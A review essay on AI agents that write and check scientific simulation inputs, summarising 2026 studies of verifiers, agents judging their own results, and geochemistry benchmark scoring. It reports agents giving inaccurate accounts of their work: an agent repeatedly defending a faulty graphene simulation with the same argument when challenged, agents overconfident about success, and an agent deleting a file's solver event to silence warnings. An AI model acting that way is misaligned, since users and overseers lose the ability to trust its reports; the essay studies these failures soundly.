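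A violation usually changes the answer. Song and colleagues solved the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions. Of the 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was almost twice the size of the correct solution. Of the 48 comparable files that satisfied every check, 42 were within 1%. Two of the other six were off by about 100%, because the meshes in both the model's file and the expert's were too coarse to capture a reaction layer about 0.3 millimetres thick. The verifier does not check meshes, so a file that passes may describe the right problem and still give a wrong solution.

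### Repair depends on the specification

Song and colleagues also tested whether the verifier's report helps a model repair its input file. Because a user with a new request has no expert file to compare with, each model first wrote its own specification of the request. It then wrote an input file and had one chance to correct it. In one version, the model checked its own work. In another, it received the verifier's report, which compared the file with the model's specification. The score was the share of checks the file passed against the expert reference, with more weight on serious errors.

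The report raised GPT-6 Sol's score by 0.024 relative to the self-check, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.037 and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.048. The harm came from cases where a model had misread the request but still written the right code. The report listed that code as a violation, and the model changed it to match the misreading. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse. An execution test would have missed the harm, since more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report (143) than after the self-check (138).

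When the expert's specification replaced the model's own, the report beat the self-check for all four models tested, by 0.018 to 0.038. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.798 to 0.911. The self-check alone reached 0.886 with the expert's specification, so about three-quarters of the gain came from seeing the correct specification. For GPT-5.4, that share was about half.

### Execution success in other benchmarks

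*MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches MOOSE's documentation and checks and repairs its input files. With GPT 5.2, the agent raised the share of inputs that ran from 5% to 89.5% over 200 requests. The paper states that a simulation can run with the wrong equations, and tests for this separately on ten problems with known solutions. All ten inputs matched the request, according to a language model judge, and eight ran and were accurate enough.

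Many benchmarks don't check simulation results numerically. Shi and Zhang (2026) compared engineering benchmarks in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* and found only two that do. The others accept a simulation if it runs or is judged acceptable by a language model. On FoamBench, a set of 110 fluid-flow cases, Shi and Zhang found that scores from the two approaches differed by about 20 percentage points in some configurations.

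In the same study, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 largely avoided this gap, matching the reference flow closely enough in 106 of the 110 cases. The agent could run and repair its files, and it had to read a relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials, it matched the flow in 89. The FoamBench cases are adapted from official tutorials, so an agent would get less help from them on an unfamiliar problem.

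*Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 30 urban wind tasks. On 28 of them, the agent earned at least 60 of 100 points, the maximum for complete and well-organised files. But it got credit for its numbers on only six, because an independent program usually could not recompute them from the raw output. In one task, the agent solved all three required cases but left one case's raw wind speeds out of its list of evidence. Adding checks during the run raised the number of tasks with credit from six to 17. A failure here means that nobody could trace the reported number to a simulation, though the physics may still have been right.

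### Checks before and after execution

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a workflow that combines several kinds of check. Its agent uses a program called GEOS to simulate carbon dioxide storage in underground rock. A result is accepted only if it passes every check that applies.

| When | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Does the file have a valid structure? | Every required entry is present |
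| Before | Are the values physically possible together? | The density of the rock is positive |
| Before | Does the setup match the request? | The injection rate is the requested one |
| After | Does the result obey the physics? | The stored mass equals the injected mass |
| After | Does the result match the request? | The stored mass stays constant after injection stops |

An early failure shows why the workflow needs both physics checks and comparisons with the request. The user asked for 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The agent's files specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second and continued the injection past day 1,460. At 10 kilograms per second until the last day, the simulation would store 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass-balance check still passed because the simulation accounted for all the injected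 gas.

Taverniers and colleagues compared four versions of the workflow on two storage problems, with ten attempts per problem for each version. With no extra help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a structurally valid file in five of 20 attempts. With documentation and worked examples, all 20 files were valid, but none led to an accepted result. Adding code that tidied up the files did not help by itself. In all ten attempts at one problem, the starting pressure and temperature did not match the request. All 20 attempts succeeded once ordinary code also calculated the starting conditions and well settings from the request (a Wilson interval of 84% to 100%).

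So the checks kept faulty results from counting as successes, and the calculations done by ordinary code made the results acceptable. Taverniers and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems had also guided the development of that code. The 20 successes therefore show that the workflow is reliable on problems its developers prepared it for, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

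The workflow also limits what a repair may change. During development, the agent rewrote a whole file to get rid of some warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without simulating anything. In a later test, the agent could make only small edits to existing files, and it fixed three planted defects with one edit each. The researchers already expected it to be able to repair these defects.

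In another test, Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in a valid file and turned off the checks that run before execution. Four defects stopped the simulation, the physics checks caught one, and two went undetected. In one of these two, the caprock, the layer that should keep the gas underground, was as permeable as the storage rock. The results matched those of the correct setup over the simulated period, so only a comparison of each layer with the request would reveal the error. One of the workflow's input checks is too loose to catch it, because it only tests whether at least one permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value.

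### Incomplete requests and false alarms

A setup can be checked against a request only if the request is specific enough to show whether the setup is right. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, point out that descriptions of simulations usually leave choices open, and that different choices can produce different models that are all physically valid. Their agent, which simulates flow through underground rock, logs its assumptions, but the log omits any choice the agent leaves to the simulator's default settings. In the MOOSE benchmark, an expert has already made these choices. For a new request, the user could review a short specification before the agent writes the input file, which would also catch the misreadings that spoiled some of the repairs.

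A strict comparison can also reject a legitimate alternative. One model used an equivalent diffusion equation to describe the stretching of an elastic bar, and the verifier flagged it although the solution was right. Song and colleagues say the verifier would also flag a different system of units or a mirror image of the geometry. Even a real difference may not affect the result. Adhikari and colleagues' heat-flow agent made up material properties, but some of the final temperatures were still correct.

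The violation rates therefore depend partly on the rules. At first, the verifier also checked the initial values in steady problems, where they are usually only a starting guess for the solver. Song and colleagues dropped this check after finding that some of the flagged files gave accurate solutions. They report results with and without the check, and including it raises Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate from 41% to 48%.

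The method is also hard to transfer to some simulators. It would suit FEniCS, where users write out the equations term by term, but OpenFOAM, which FoamBench and the urban wind tasks use, does not expose them in the same way. Taverniers and colleagues tried using a language model to review requirements that their fixed checks did not cover. It found all 12 planted contradictions but approved only one of 12 valid inputs, so they left it out of their main tests.

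## Agents judging the validity of their own simulations

Song and colleagues' verifier needs a correct specification, but new simulations often lack one, along with a reference value. The agent that ran the simulation is then the easiest judge to use. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) describe an agent that judged its own simulation and kept defending a wrong result when a researcher questioned it.

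### A graphene furnace in six stages

The task was to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil. Methane, hydrogen and argon flow at low pressure through a tube furnace that heats them from 300 to 1,273 kelvin. The methane deposits carbon on the copper and the hydrogen etches some of it away. A MOOSE model of this process must combine heat transfer, gas flow, the transport of each gas and the surface chemistry.

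The lead researcher had a background in electrical engineering and had never used MOOSE or modelled this process. The researcher worked with two coding agents, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When they asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt, neither agent produced one that converged. Each agent then built the model in six stages, once with only the geometry and process settings and once with four extra instructions from the research literature. The researcher set a test for each stage in advance.

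| Stage | Physics | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | Methane stays uniform when there is no reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | The gas speeds up in line with its expansion |
| 5 | Transport in an expanding gas | Mass error below 1%, and methane still uniform without a reaction |
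| 6 | Surface reaction | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane balanced to 0.3%, and stage 5 restored when the reaction is off |

The extra instructions helped most at stage 6, where they cut the number of prompts from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. Chiang and He sorted the failures into eight categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | No copper foil in the model |
| Missing physics | No term for methane carried by the flow |
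| Unsuitable software component | A transport component that does not accept a density |
| Wrong form of equation | Methane transport that ignores changes in gas density |
| Units and parameters | Inlet speed of 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s |
| Numerical stability | Coverage above 1 |
| Coupling between parts | A surface reaction that uses the inlet methane level everywhere |
| Confident misvalidation | A physical explanation for a result that comes from a bug |

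A "false summit" is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics, much like a silent error. "Silent drift" is an unchecked value that passes from stage to stage, such as the wrong inlet speed. That speed passed the stage 3 test because the test compares two speeds within the simulation, which gives the same result at any inlet speed. The researcher found the error 13 prompts later.

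### Why the missing factor matters

Let θ be the share of the copper that graphene covers. In the corrected Claude model, it changes at the rate

dθ/dt = R_dep(1 − θ) − R_etch θ,

where R_dep and R_etch are the rates of deposition and etching. The factor (1 − θ) is the share of copper that is still bare. Carbon in this model can attach only to bare copper, so growth slows as the surface fills. Coverage settles where the two terms balance, at θ = R_dep/(R_dep + R_etch), which is 0.95 at the published rates.

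Deposition is about 19 times as fast as etching. Without the factor, the two terms would balance at θ = 19, meaning graphene would cover the copper 19 times over. If etching were also left out, coverage would never stop growing. If the program caps coverage at 1, a plot shows a full surface in both cases, and a newcomer could easily mistake this for self-limiting growth.

### How the agent defended its results

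The episode took place at stage 6 with Claude, which had the extra instructions. One of them called for coverage that stays within bounds, and the agent had repeatedly discussed self-limiting growth, but its first model left out both the factor and the etching. Coverage saturated, but the methane level did not detectably change. The agent attributed the steady level to a low Damköhler number, which is the ratio of the reaction rate to the rate at which the gas supplies fresh methane. When the ratio is low, methane arrives much faster than the surface uses it up, so its level hardly changes.

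The agent's next revision had a reaction boundary with no effect, a fixed methane concentration and inconsistent units. The agent gave the same explanation. In the revision after that, an inverted formula for gas density sped up deposition so much that coverage reached 0.985 in half a second, about 200 times faster than Chiang and He expected. Yet the simulation converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost perfect. None of the stage 6 tests checked the growth rate.

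When the researcher raised the anomaly, the agent again cited the Damköhler number. After a second prompt, it gave a more detailed version of the argument, and after a third, it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. The researcher found the faults only by going through the equations and code by hand.

A low Damköhler number means that the reaction is slow compared with the supply of gas. This can explain why the methane level stays steady, but not why the surface fills in half a second. GPT used the same argument in both of its staged trajectories, where bugs had reduced deposition to almost nothing. The argument was therefore offered as an explanation for both a reaction that was 200 times too fast and one that was barely happening, so it didn't help tell a sound simulation from a faulty one.

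The paper gives inconsistent explanations for the speed-up, and in places attributes it to the missing factor. At the published rates, 90% coverage takes about 5,100 seconds in the correct model and about 1,650 seconds without the factor and etching. Omitting both therefore explains roughly a threefold speed-up, and the revision history suggests that the density formula caused the rest. The expected timescale is also uncertain. Chiang and He put it at around 100 seconds, but the rates in their corrected Claude model imply about half an hour. Half a second is far too short by either estimate.

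The evidence is four staged trajectories with 71 prompts in total, all by one researcher, who also classified the failures. The agent defended its result through repeated challenges in only one trajectory, but in three of the four it confidently misjudged whether a result was valid at least once. These trajectories show that the problem can occur with models from two companies, but not how often it does. In a particle-detector study, *Position* (2026), an agent also defended claims that its own tables refuted.

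### Judging code before and after running it

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement on a larger scale. They collected 32 short Python programs that solve standard equations for heat, waves and fluid flow. They then made a faulty version of each that still ran, for example by reversing a sign or adding a spurious term. Each of these 64 programs appeared in four forms: with its original comments, with no comments, with misleading comments from another kind of solver, and with meaningless variable and function names. This made 256 programs in all.

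Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions before giving a final verdict. In each action, they could modify and run the simulator or run a separate diagnostic on the code and saved output. Before accepting the verdict, the software showed the model the original program again, because in early trials a model had reported a defect that it had introduced itself while rewriting the code.

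Accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 with its reasoning turned off. Gemini 3.7 at its high reasoning setting gained only 1.9 points, but it had already reached 93% by reading alone. Berman and colleagues did not test a second look without the tools, so some of these gains may come from the second look itself.

Misleading comments had a large effect on the weakest version, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning, which accepted only 25% of the valid programs that had such comments, even after running the code. Across all four wordings, it correctly rejected 121 of the 128 faulty programs, but this is less impressive given how many valid programs it also rejected.

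A fairer measure is how often a model gave a faulty program a higher validity score than its sound counterpart. Gemini 2.5 without reasoning did this in 12% of pairs before execution and 13% after. With reasoning, the rate fell from 15% before execution to 6% after. Gemini 3.7's rate was at or near zero throughout, and misleading wording never led it to reverse a correct verdict.

Names in the code can affect how a model judges other material. In a related test, eight open-weight models compared a program, its equations, a description and its numerical output, and had to say which, if any, was inconsistent with the others. They identified the inconsistent item 4.0 percentage points less often when the names in the code were meaningless. The drop was 6.4 points when the error was in the equations and the code was correct. The models also reported a conflict in 47% of the cases where all four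 items agreed.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Berman and colleagues also checked the explanations the Gemini models gave when they correctly rejected a faulty program. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the explanations and could compare the faulty code with the original. For Gemini 2.5 with reasoning, 21% of the explanations made a false claim about the code and 31% missed every defect that made the program invalid. Gemini 3.7 always identified at least one real defect, and 3% to 5% of its explanations made false claims.

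A human expert independently graded 20 of the explanations and agreed with the automatic grader on whether 18 of them contained false claims. In the other two, both by Gemini 2.5, the automatic grader reported a false claim and the expert did not. The 21% figure may therefore be slightly too high.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning ran a fluid-flow solver that had a reversed sign, and the solution broke down into invalid numbers. The model rejected the program but attributed the failure to the calculation of the shock speed, which was correct. The rejection would have kept a user from relying on the simulation, but a user who followed the explanation would have changed correct code and left the reversed sign in place.

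The agents in this study judged programs that people or another model had written. Judging their own work may be harder, since an agent that misunderstands the physics when it writes a simulation may expect the same wrong result when it checks the output.

### Asking again and running a test

When a user asks an agent to reconsider, the agent can repeat its earlier reasoning in more convincing words, as Claude did with the graphene model. A test is different if its outcome could show that the simulation is wrong. Chiang and He recommend two such tests for their model:

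- **Turn off the surface reaction.** The methane level should then vary by no more than 0.01% between inlet and outlet. In an earlier model, a faulty transport equation had reduced methane to 27% of its inlet level, which looked like the effect of a real reaction.
- **Estimate the growth time separately.** Dividing the number of carbon sites by the deposition rate, both per unit area, gives the expected timescale. If the simulated surface fills more than ten times faster, the user should reject the result whatever the agent says.

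The growth-time estimate would have ruled out the half-second result immediately. In one GPT trajectory, a similar test, making the copper artificially thick, revealed the density error that caused the missing reaction.

In *vibe physics*, Schwartz, a physicist, describes the same contrast. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a quantum field theory calculation. After a few days of corrections, he asked the agent to look for mistakes and it found no more, although a central formula was still wrong. He then named standard cross-checks, such as comparing the result with known limiting cases, and each one revealed bugs. The agent completed each check in about five minutes, but it had not known which checks to run.

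*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a general benchmark, found that models improved their answers by reconsidering them or by consulting outside sources, but consulting outside sources helped more consistently. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Their estimates were most realistic when the researchers asked them to look for bugs.

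A test also has to be able to detect the fault. In the study by Berman and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 missed a spurious force in a wave simulation. It ran a diagnostic, found the output matched the values it expected, and accepted the program. But the diagnostic relied on the faulty simulator's behaviour being correct, so it could not reveal the extra force.

### Leaving the verdict to fixed tests

A system's developers can choose the tests in advance and write them in ordinary code. Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this in *AutoMOOSE*, a system that simulates how crystal grains grow in metals. For each completed run, the code tests whether the number of grains starts at the requested value, never increases, and falls at the rate that theory predicts. Of 25 benchmark tasks, 19 led to completed simulations with measurable grain growth, but only 15 passed all the tests.

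In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) compared a model's own verdicts with those of fixed, coded checks. They introduced faults into the records of a sound fluid-flow simulation, 13 of which were visible to the model. Without the check results, the model accepted 12 of the 13 every time, including one where the record stated that the solver had not finished. When it could see the check results, it accepted none.

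The two setups also used different instructions. The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was small, so a stronger one might do better alone. A fixed rule with no language model reached the same verdicts as the full system. Coded checks can also be wrong. One misclassified a routine start-up message as a fatal error and stopped a sound run.

A model can be useful for catching faults that are visible in a simulation's output. In *AI CFD Scientist* (2026), a model that examined plots of finished simulations flagged 14 of 16 planted failures, including every case of missing output, implausible magnitudes and corrupted data. It missed two of the four simulations that had stopped too early, because the researchers had also changed the planned end time and the plots looked complete.

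Other faults appear only in comparison with another model of the same system. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had an agent build factory simulations, and 93 of its 108 attempts were valid. The other 15 ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models exposed all 15.

In another case, an agent rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop in two programs. Comparing the results exposed an error in the published model, which experts had built. After the researchers corrected it, all the versions agreed to within 1%. Agreement between the agent's two versions alone would have been weaker evidence, because the same agent wrote both.

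## What accuracy hides on two hundred geochemistry questions

The researcher in the graphene study had no reference value to check the agent's arguments against. PHREEQC-MCQ-200, a benchmark from July 2026, has a reference answer for each of its 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water, so a program can do the grading. Claude Opus 4.6 got 83.5% of the questions right and GPT-5.1 got 54.0%. When the developers repeated the test with GPT-5.1, its answers to 59% of the questions switched between right and wrong. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 23.5% because the grader could read just 50 of its answers, 47 of which were right.

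These models are no longer current. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested two successors to GPT-5.4, and Lee and Rondinelli's chemistry agent already ran on Claude Opus 5. The scores are still useful for assessing the measures, but they don't show what agents can do now.

### Questions with one right answer

Among other uses, the US Geological Survey's PHREEQC can work out what forms dissolved substances take and how they react as water flows (Charlton, Parkhurst and Appelo, 2023, *R Interface to Geochemical Modeling Software*). One question asks for the pH of pure water after a thousandth of a mole of sulphuric acid is added, and offers 2.750, 2.751 (the right answer), 2.748 and 2.745. The 200 questions come from only 21 scenarios, because one simulation can supply many quantities to ask about.

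The agent has tools to write a file, read a file, list files and run PHREEQC. It can take up to 24 steps and must write its chosen letter to a file in an exact format. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so any variation between runs comes from the language model.

Each question has four fixed options, so grading needs no tolerance and no human or automatic judge. Random guessing gives a baseline of 25% on average, and answering A every time would score 31.5%, because A is the right answer to 63 of the 200 questions. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a rough estimate is not enough.

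The multiple-choice format doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. If a faulty simulation gives a value that matches no option, the agent can pick the nearest one and may be right by luck. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the traces for the right values. Depending on the model and test condition, the agent had seen the right value in only 69% to 95% of the runs in which it answered a numerical question correctly.

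The agent can also use the options to detect its own mistakes. It is instructed that if its value matches no option, the input is probably wrong and it should try again. Zhang and colleagues found 1,039 runs in which a Claude or GPT agent never computed the right value, and in 926 of those it never computed any of the three wrong options either. Someone simulating an unknown system has no options to check against. When the researchers removed the options, GPT-5.4 answered 59% of 145 questions correctly, compared with 73% of 158 questions with options. The two sets of questions are not identical, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the options help.

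Zhang and colleagues also rechecked all 200 questions and found 42 defective. Nine had missing units and one had the wrong answer marked as correct. In 17 others, the digit that decided the answer changed when the researchers tightened the solver's tolerance or altered its step size. PHREEQC would give the same value every time at the original settings, but the calculation had not converged closely enough to separate the answer options. On the 158 sound questions, Opus's score rises to 87.3%. The figures below are for all 200 questions unless stated otherwise.

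### Kept, gained and lost answers

The developers first asked each model to answer without tools, then compared those answers, question by question, with the ones it gave with tools. An answer is kept if the model was right both times, gained if it was right only with tools, and lost if it was right only without them. Retention is the share of the original right answers that the model kept.

Opus 4.6 got 84 questions right without tools and 167 with them. With tools, it still got 70 of the original 84 right, a retention of 83.3%. It lost the other 14 and gained 97 new ones, and this net gain of 83 questions raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 83.5%.

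| Model | Without tools | With tools | Kept | Gained | Lost | Retention | Gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 70 | 97 | 14 | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 64 | 104 | 10 | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 35 | 110 | 19 | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 31 | 77 | 24 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 46 | 62 | 32 | 59.0% | 50.8% |

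The gain rate is the share of questions a model got right with tools among those it had got wrong without them.

The last two columns suggest that a model's earlier success on a question had little bearing on whether it got that question right with tools. With tools, Opus got 83.3% of the questions it had previously got right and 83.6% of those it had previously got wrong. GPT-5.4 has the widest gap, and chance alone would produce one that size about one time in six. The developers instead concluded that, for the weaker models, tools were turning existing ability into errors.

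Most of the lost answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, on questions that the agent then failed at its usual rate. Other evidence also points to guessing. Without tools, Sonnet chose C 101 times, although C was the right answer only 48 times. Without tools or answer options, GPT-5.4 got at most 3% of the questions right. Retention would be more informative on questions that a model can answer unaided without guessing, where it should be close to 100%.

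The counts also come from one run with tools and one without. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of a small model each question ten times. Comparing single answers would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found would have been noise. Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times. When they compared single answers drawn at random, 175 questions appeared to go from right to wrong with a newer model. Only 87 of these were reliable declines, and on eight the newer model was reliably better.

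### Right values that agents did not use

Tools can still make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In a separate study, *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the protocol for calling tools can itself lower a model's performance, which they call the "tool-use tax". The geochemistry traces show a more specific cause.

In the sulphuric acid question, GPT-5.1 told PHREEQC to copy the pH into a separate file, which shows more digits than the main report. The file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. It never opened the main report, which showed 2.751.

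Whether an agent opens the report depends partly on the format the report comes in. PHREEQC's reports can run to 846,800 characters, so the developers compared two formats. The agent received either the report's text directly, up to 100,000 characters, or a table of contents from which it had to open the sections it wanted.

| Model | Table of contents | Report text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 83.0% |
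| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The table of contents cut the amount of text Sonnet processed by 61% without lowering its accuracy, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did worse with it. The developers first thought these models could not navigate the report. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulator calls in the traces. For each run, they determined whether the agent had computed the right value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had given it as the answer.

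With the table of contents, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and usually relied on files they had defined themselves. GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often with the table of contents as with the report text. Once it had seen that value, it answered correctly 95% of the time with the report text but only 82% of the time with the table of contents.

Telling the agent to round correctly did not help, but telling it to take the answer from the main report raised the 82% to 99%. This suggests that the choice of file mattered more than an inability to round.

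GPT-5.4 had the same habit, skipping the report in 42% of runs with the table of contents and losing answers as a result. Its overall accuracy did not show this loss because it also computed the right value more often in that format, and the two effects roughly cancelled. When the researchers told it which file to use, its accuracy on the sound questions rose from about 73% to 82%.

Wrong setups were a more common problem than misread output. A geochemist reviewed the 55 errors GPT-5.4 made with the table of contents and attributed 33 to wrong inputs that the agent had treated as right. In 12 others, the right value was in the output but the agent did not use it. Opus's errors in an earlier evaluation included leaving out a keyword that tells PHREEQC to calculate the pH. PHREEQC then accepted the starting pH as given and finished normally, a silent error like those in the MOOSE files.

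### Similar step counts, opposite failures

A typical run took seven or eight steps with each of the five Claude and GPT models. Their failed runs were very different.

| Model | Median steps, all runs | Median steps, failed runs | Failed runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 24 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 24 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 10 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
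| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 7 | 0% |

When the Claude models failed, they usually kept rewriting the input and rerunning PHREEQC until they had used all 24 steps. Most of these runs still produced an answer. Opus left no question blank and Sonnet left one. The two older GPT models usually failed by committing to an answer too early, after about as many steps as they took when they were right.

A higher limit might help some of the Claude runs, at extra cost, but it wouldn't help an agent that stops before reaching it. A user can also see when a run has reached the limit and be suspicious of its answer, but can't tell by looking whether an answer given after seven steps is right or wrong.

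In three further runs of the whole benchmark with GPT-5.1, the step count revealed little about whether the agent was right. It was right in about half of the runs that took 11 steps or fewer and about a third of the longer ones. Discarding every run longer than 11 steps would have removed 65 of the 308 wrong or missing answers, leaving 243, and would also have thrown away 31 right ones.

### Answers that Gemini did not deliver

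Gemini 3 Flash failed in another way, by often not answering. With the table of contents, it reached the limit without giving an answer on 117 of the 200 questions. The grader could not find a readable answer in 32 more runs, and another had an incomplete record. Of the 50 gradable answers left, 47 were right.

Accuracy is therefore coverage multiplied by the share of covered questions answered correctly. Gemini covered 25% of the questions and got 94% of those right, so its accuracy was 23.5%. The 94% has a Wilson interval of 84% to 98%, but like the mean errors in the quantum-chemistry study, it leaves out every question the agent did not answer.

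Without tools, Gemini had scored 38.5%, so the simulator appeared to make it worse. Giving it the report text doubled its score with the simulator, to 47.0%. The median number of file reads per question fell from nine to two, and the number of runs that reached the limit without an answer fell from 117 to 57. The score rose because Gemini finished more often, while the share of gradable answers that were right hardly changed, at 94 out of 102.

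Some of Gemini's missing answers were in a chat message instead of the required file. On the 158 sound questions, this happened 30 times with the table of contents and 40 times with the report text. If those answers were right as often as the gradable ones, Gemini's accuracy would have been about 46% instead of 28% with the table of contents, and about 74% instead of 50% with the report text. Someone reading the chat could still have used these answers, though a program that reads only the file could not.

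The same distinction can determine whether a newer model looks worse than an older one. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on an instruction-following test. The newer model scored 3.9 percentage points lower under strict grading, but only 0.04 points lower when the grader ignored small differences in format.

Declining a question also lowers accuracy as much as answering it wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave 75 of the sound questions to a person with eight years of PHREEQC experience, who could decline when no option matched. The person got 60 right, got two wrong and declined 13. Sonnet, given the table of contents, got 68 of the same questions right and failed on seven, so its accuracy was higher even though the person gave only two wrong answers.

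Changing the software around the models also changed their accuracy, enough to reverse the ranking of Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The developers ran 50 of the questions in coding agents made by the models' vendors. Sonnet scored 60% in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 80% in the benchmark's own software with the table of contents. GPT-5.4 scored 86% in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 72%. Half of Sonnet's 20 errors in Claude Code were runs that reached a limit of ten minutes or 20 turns without giving an answer. The developers had also set Codex to a medium reasoning level, which may explain some of GPT-5.4's gain.

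### A stable total over unstable answers

The developers repeated the table-of-contents test three times with each of the Claude and GPT models. GPT-5.1 varied most, scoring 49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. With the original run, the developers had four answers to each question from each model.

| Right answers out of four | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
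| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 42 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 50%, but on 118 of the 200 questions, or 59%, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. It was right at least once in four attempts on 80% of the questions (pass@4) and right all four times on only 21% (pass^4).

The total changes much less than the individual answers because gains and losses cancel. Suppose question i has a probability p_i of a right answer, and the answers are independent. Across N questions, the standard deviation of the accuracy is

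√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a fair coin toss decided whether the agent got each of the 118 unstable questions right, and that its answers to the other 82 never changed. The standard deviation of its total would be √(118 × 0.25)/200, or 2.7 percentage points, which is less than GPT-5.1's. So a model's total could be steadier than GPT-5.1's even if more than a hundred of its answers were coin tosses.

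The table also shows how many answers a rerun would change. If GPT-5.1 got a question right in one or three of the four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs disagree about it. If it got the question right in two runs, four of the six pairs disagree. Two runs therefore disagree on an average of 44 × 1/2 + 34 × 2/3 + 40 × 1/2, or about 65 questions.

Switching GPT-5.1 from the table of contents to the report text also changed 65 results. Repeating the test in the same format would have changed about as many, so these changes can't all be attributed to the format. GPT-5.1 got 42 of the questions right only with the report text and 23 right only with the table of contents. This imbalance is evidence that the format mattered, because a rerun in the same format would tend to split the changes evenly.

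Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they read 24 runs in which GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 failed with the table of contents but succeeded with the report text. In 15 of the failed runs, the agent never computed the right value. For seven of those 15 questions, it didn't compute the value with the report text either, but picked the nearest option, which happened to be correct. They attributed only seven of the 24 failures to the way the agent received or read the output.

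Tests of other agents show the same pattern. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall score over five runs had a standard deviation of just 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of the combinations of agent setup and task finished in some runs but not in others. Small early differences may be enough to cause this variation, since the coding runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

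### Questions that share a scenario

The benchmark's 200 questions also provide less evidence than 200 independent questions would, because an agent that misunderstands a scenario may get every question about it wrong. On one scenario with ten questions, Opus got all ten right and Sonnet got four. That six-question difference amounts to three percentage points on the whole benchmark, although the two models' overall scores are only half a point apart.

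Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for such groups. The standard error measures how much an average would vary with a different sample of questions. If SE is its usual value for n independent questions, the corrected value is

√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)),

where s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same scenario. If the agent tends to get questions in a scenario right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. On one reading test, Miller found that the corrected error was three times the usual one.

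Treating the questions as independent gives a Wilson interval of 66% to 78% for GPT-5.4's score of 72.5%. The developers instead averaged the scores of the 21 scenarios and resampled whole scenarios, which gave 64% to 83%. About 85 independent questions would give an interval that wide. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas, including the one corrected for clustering, can fail on small benchmarks.

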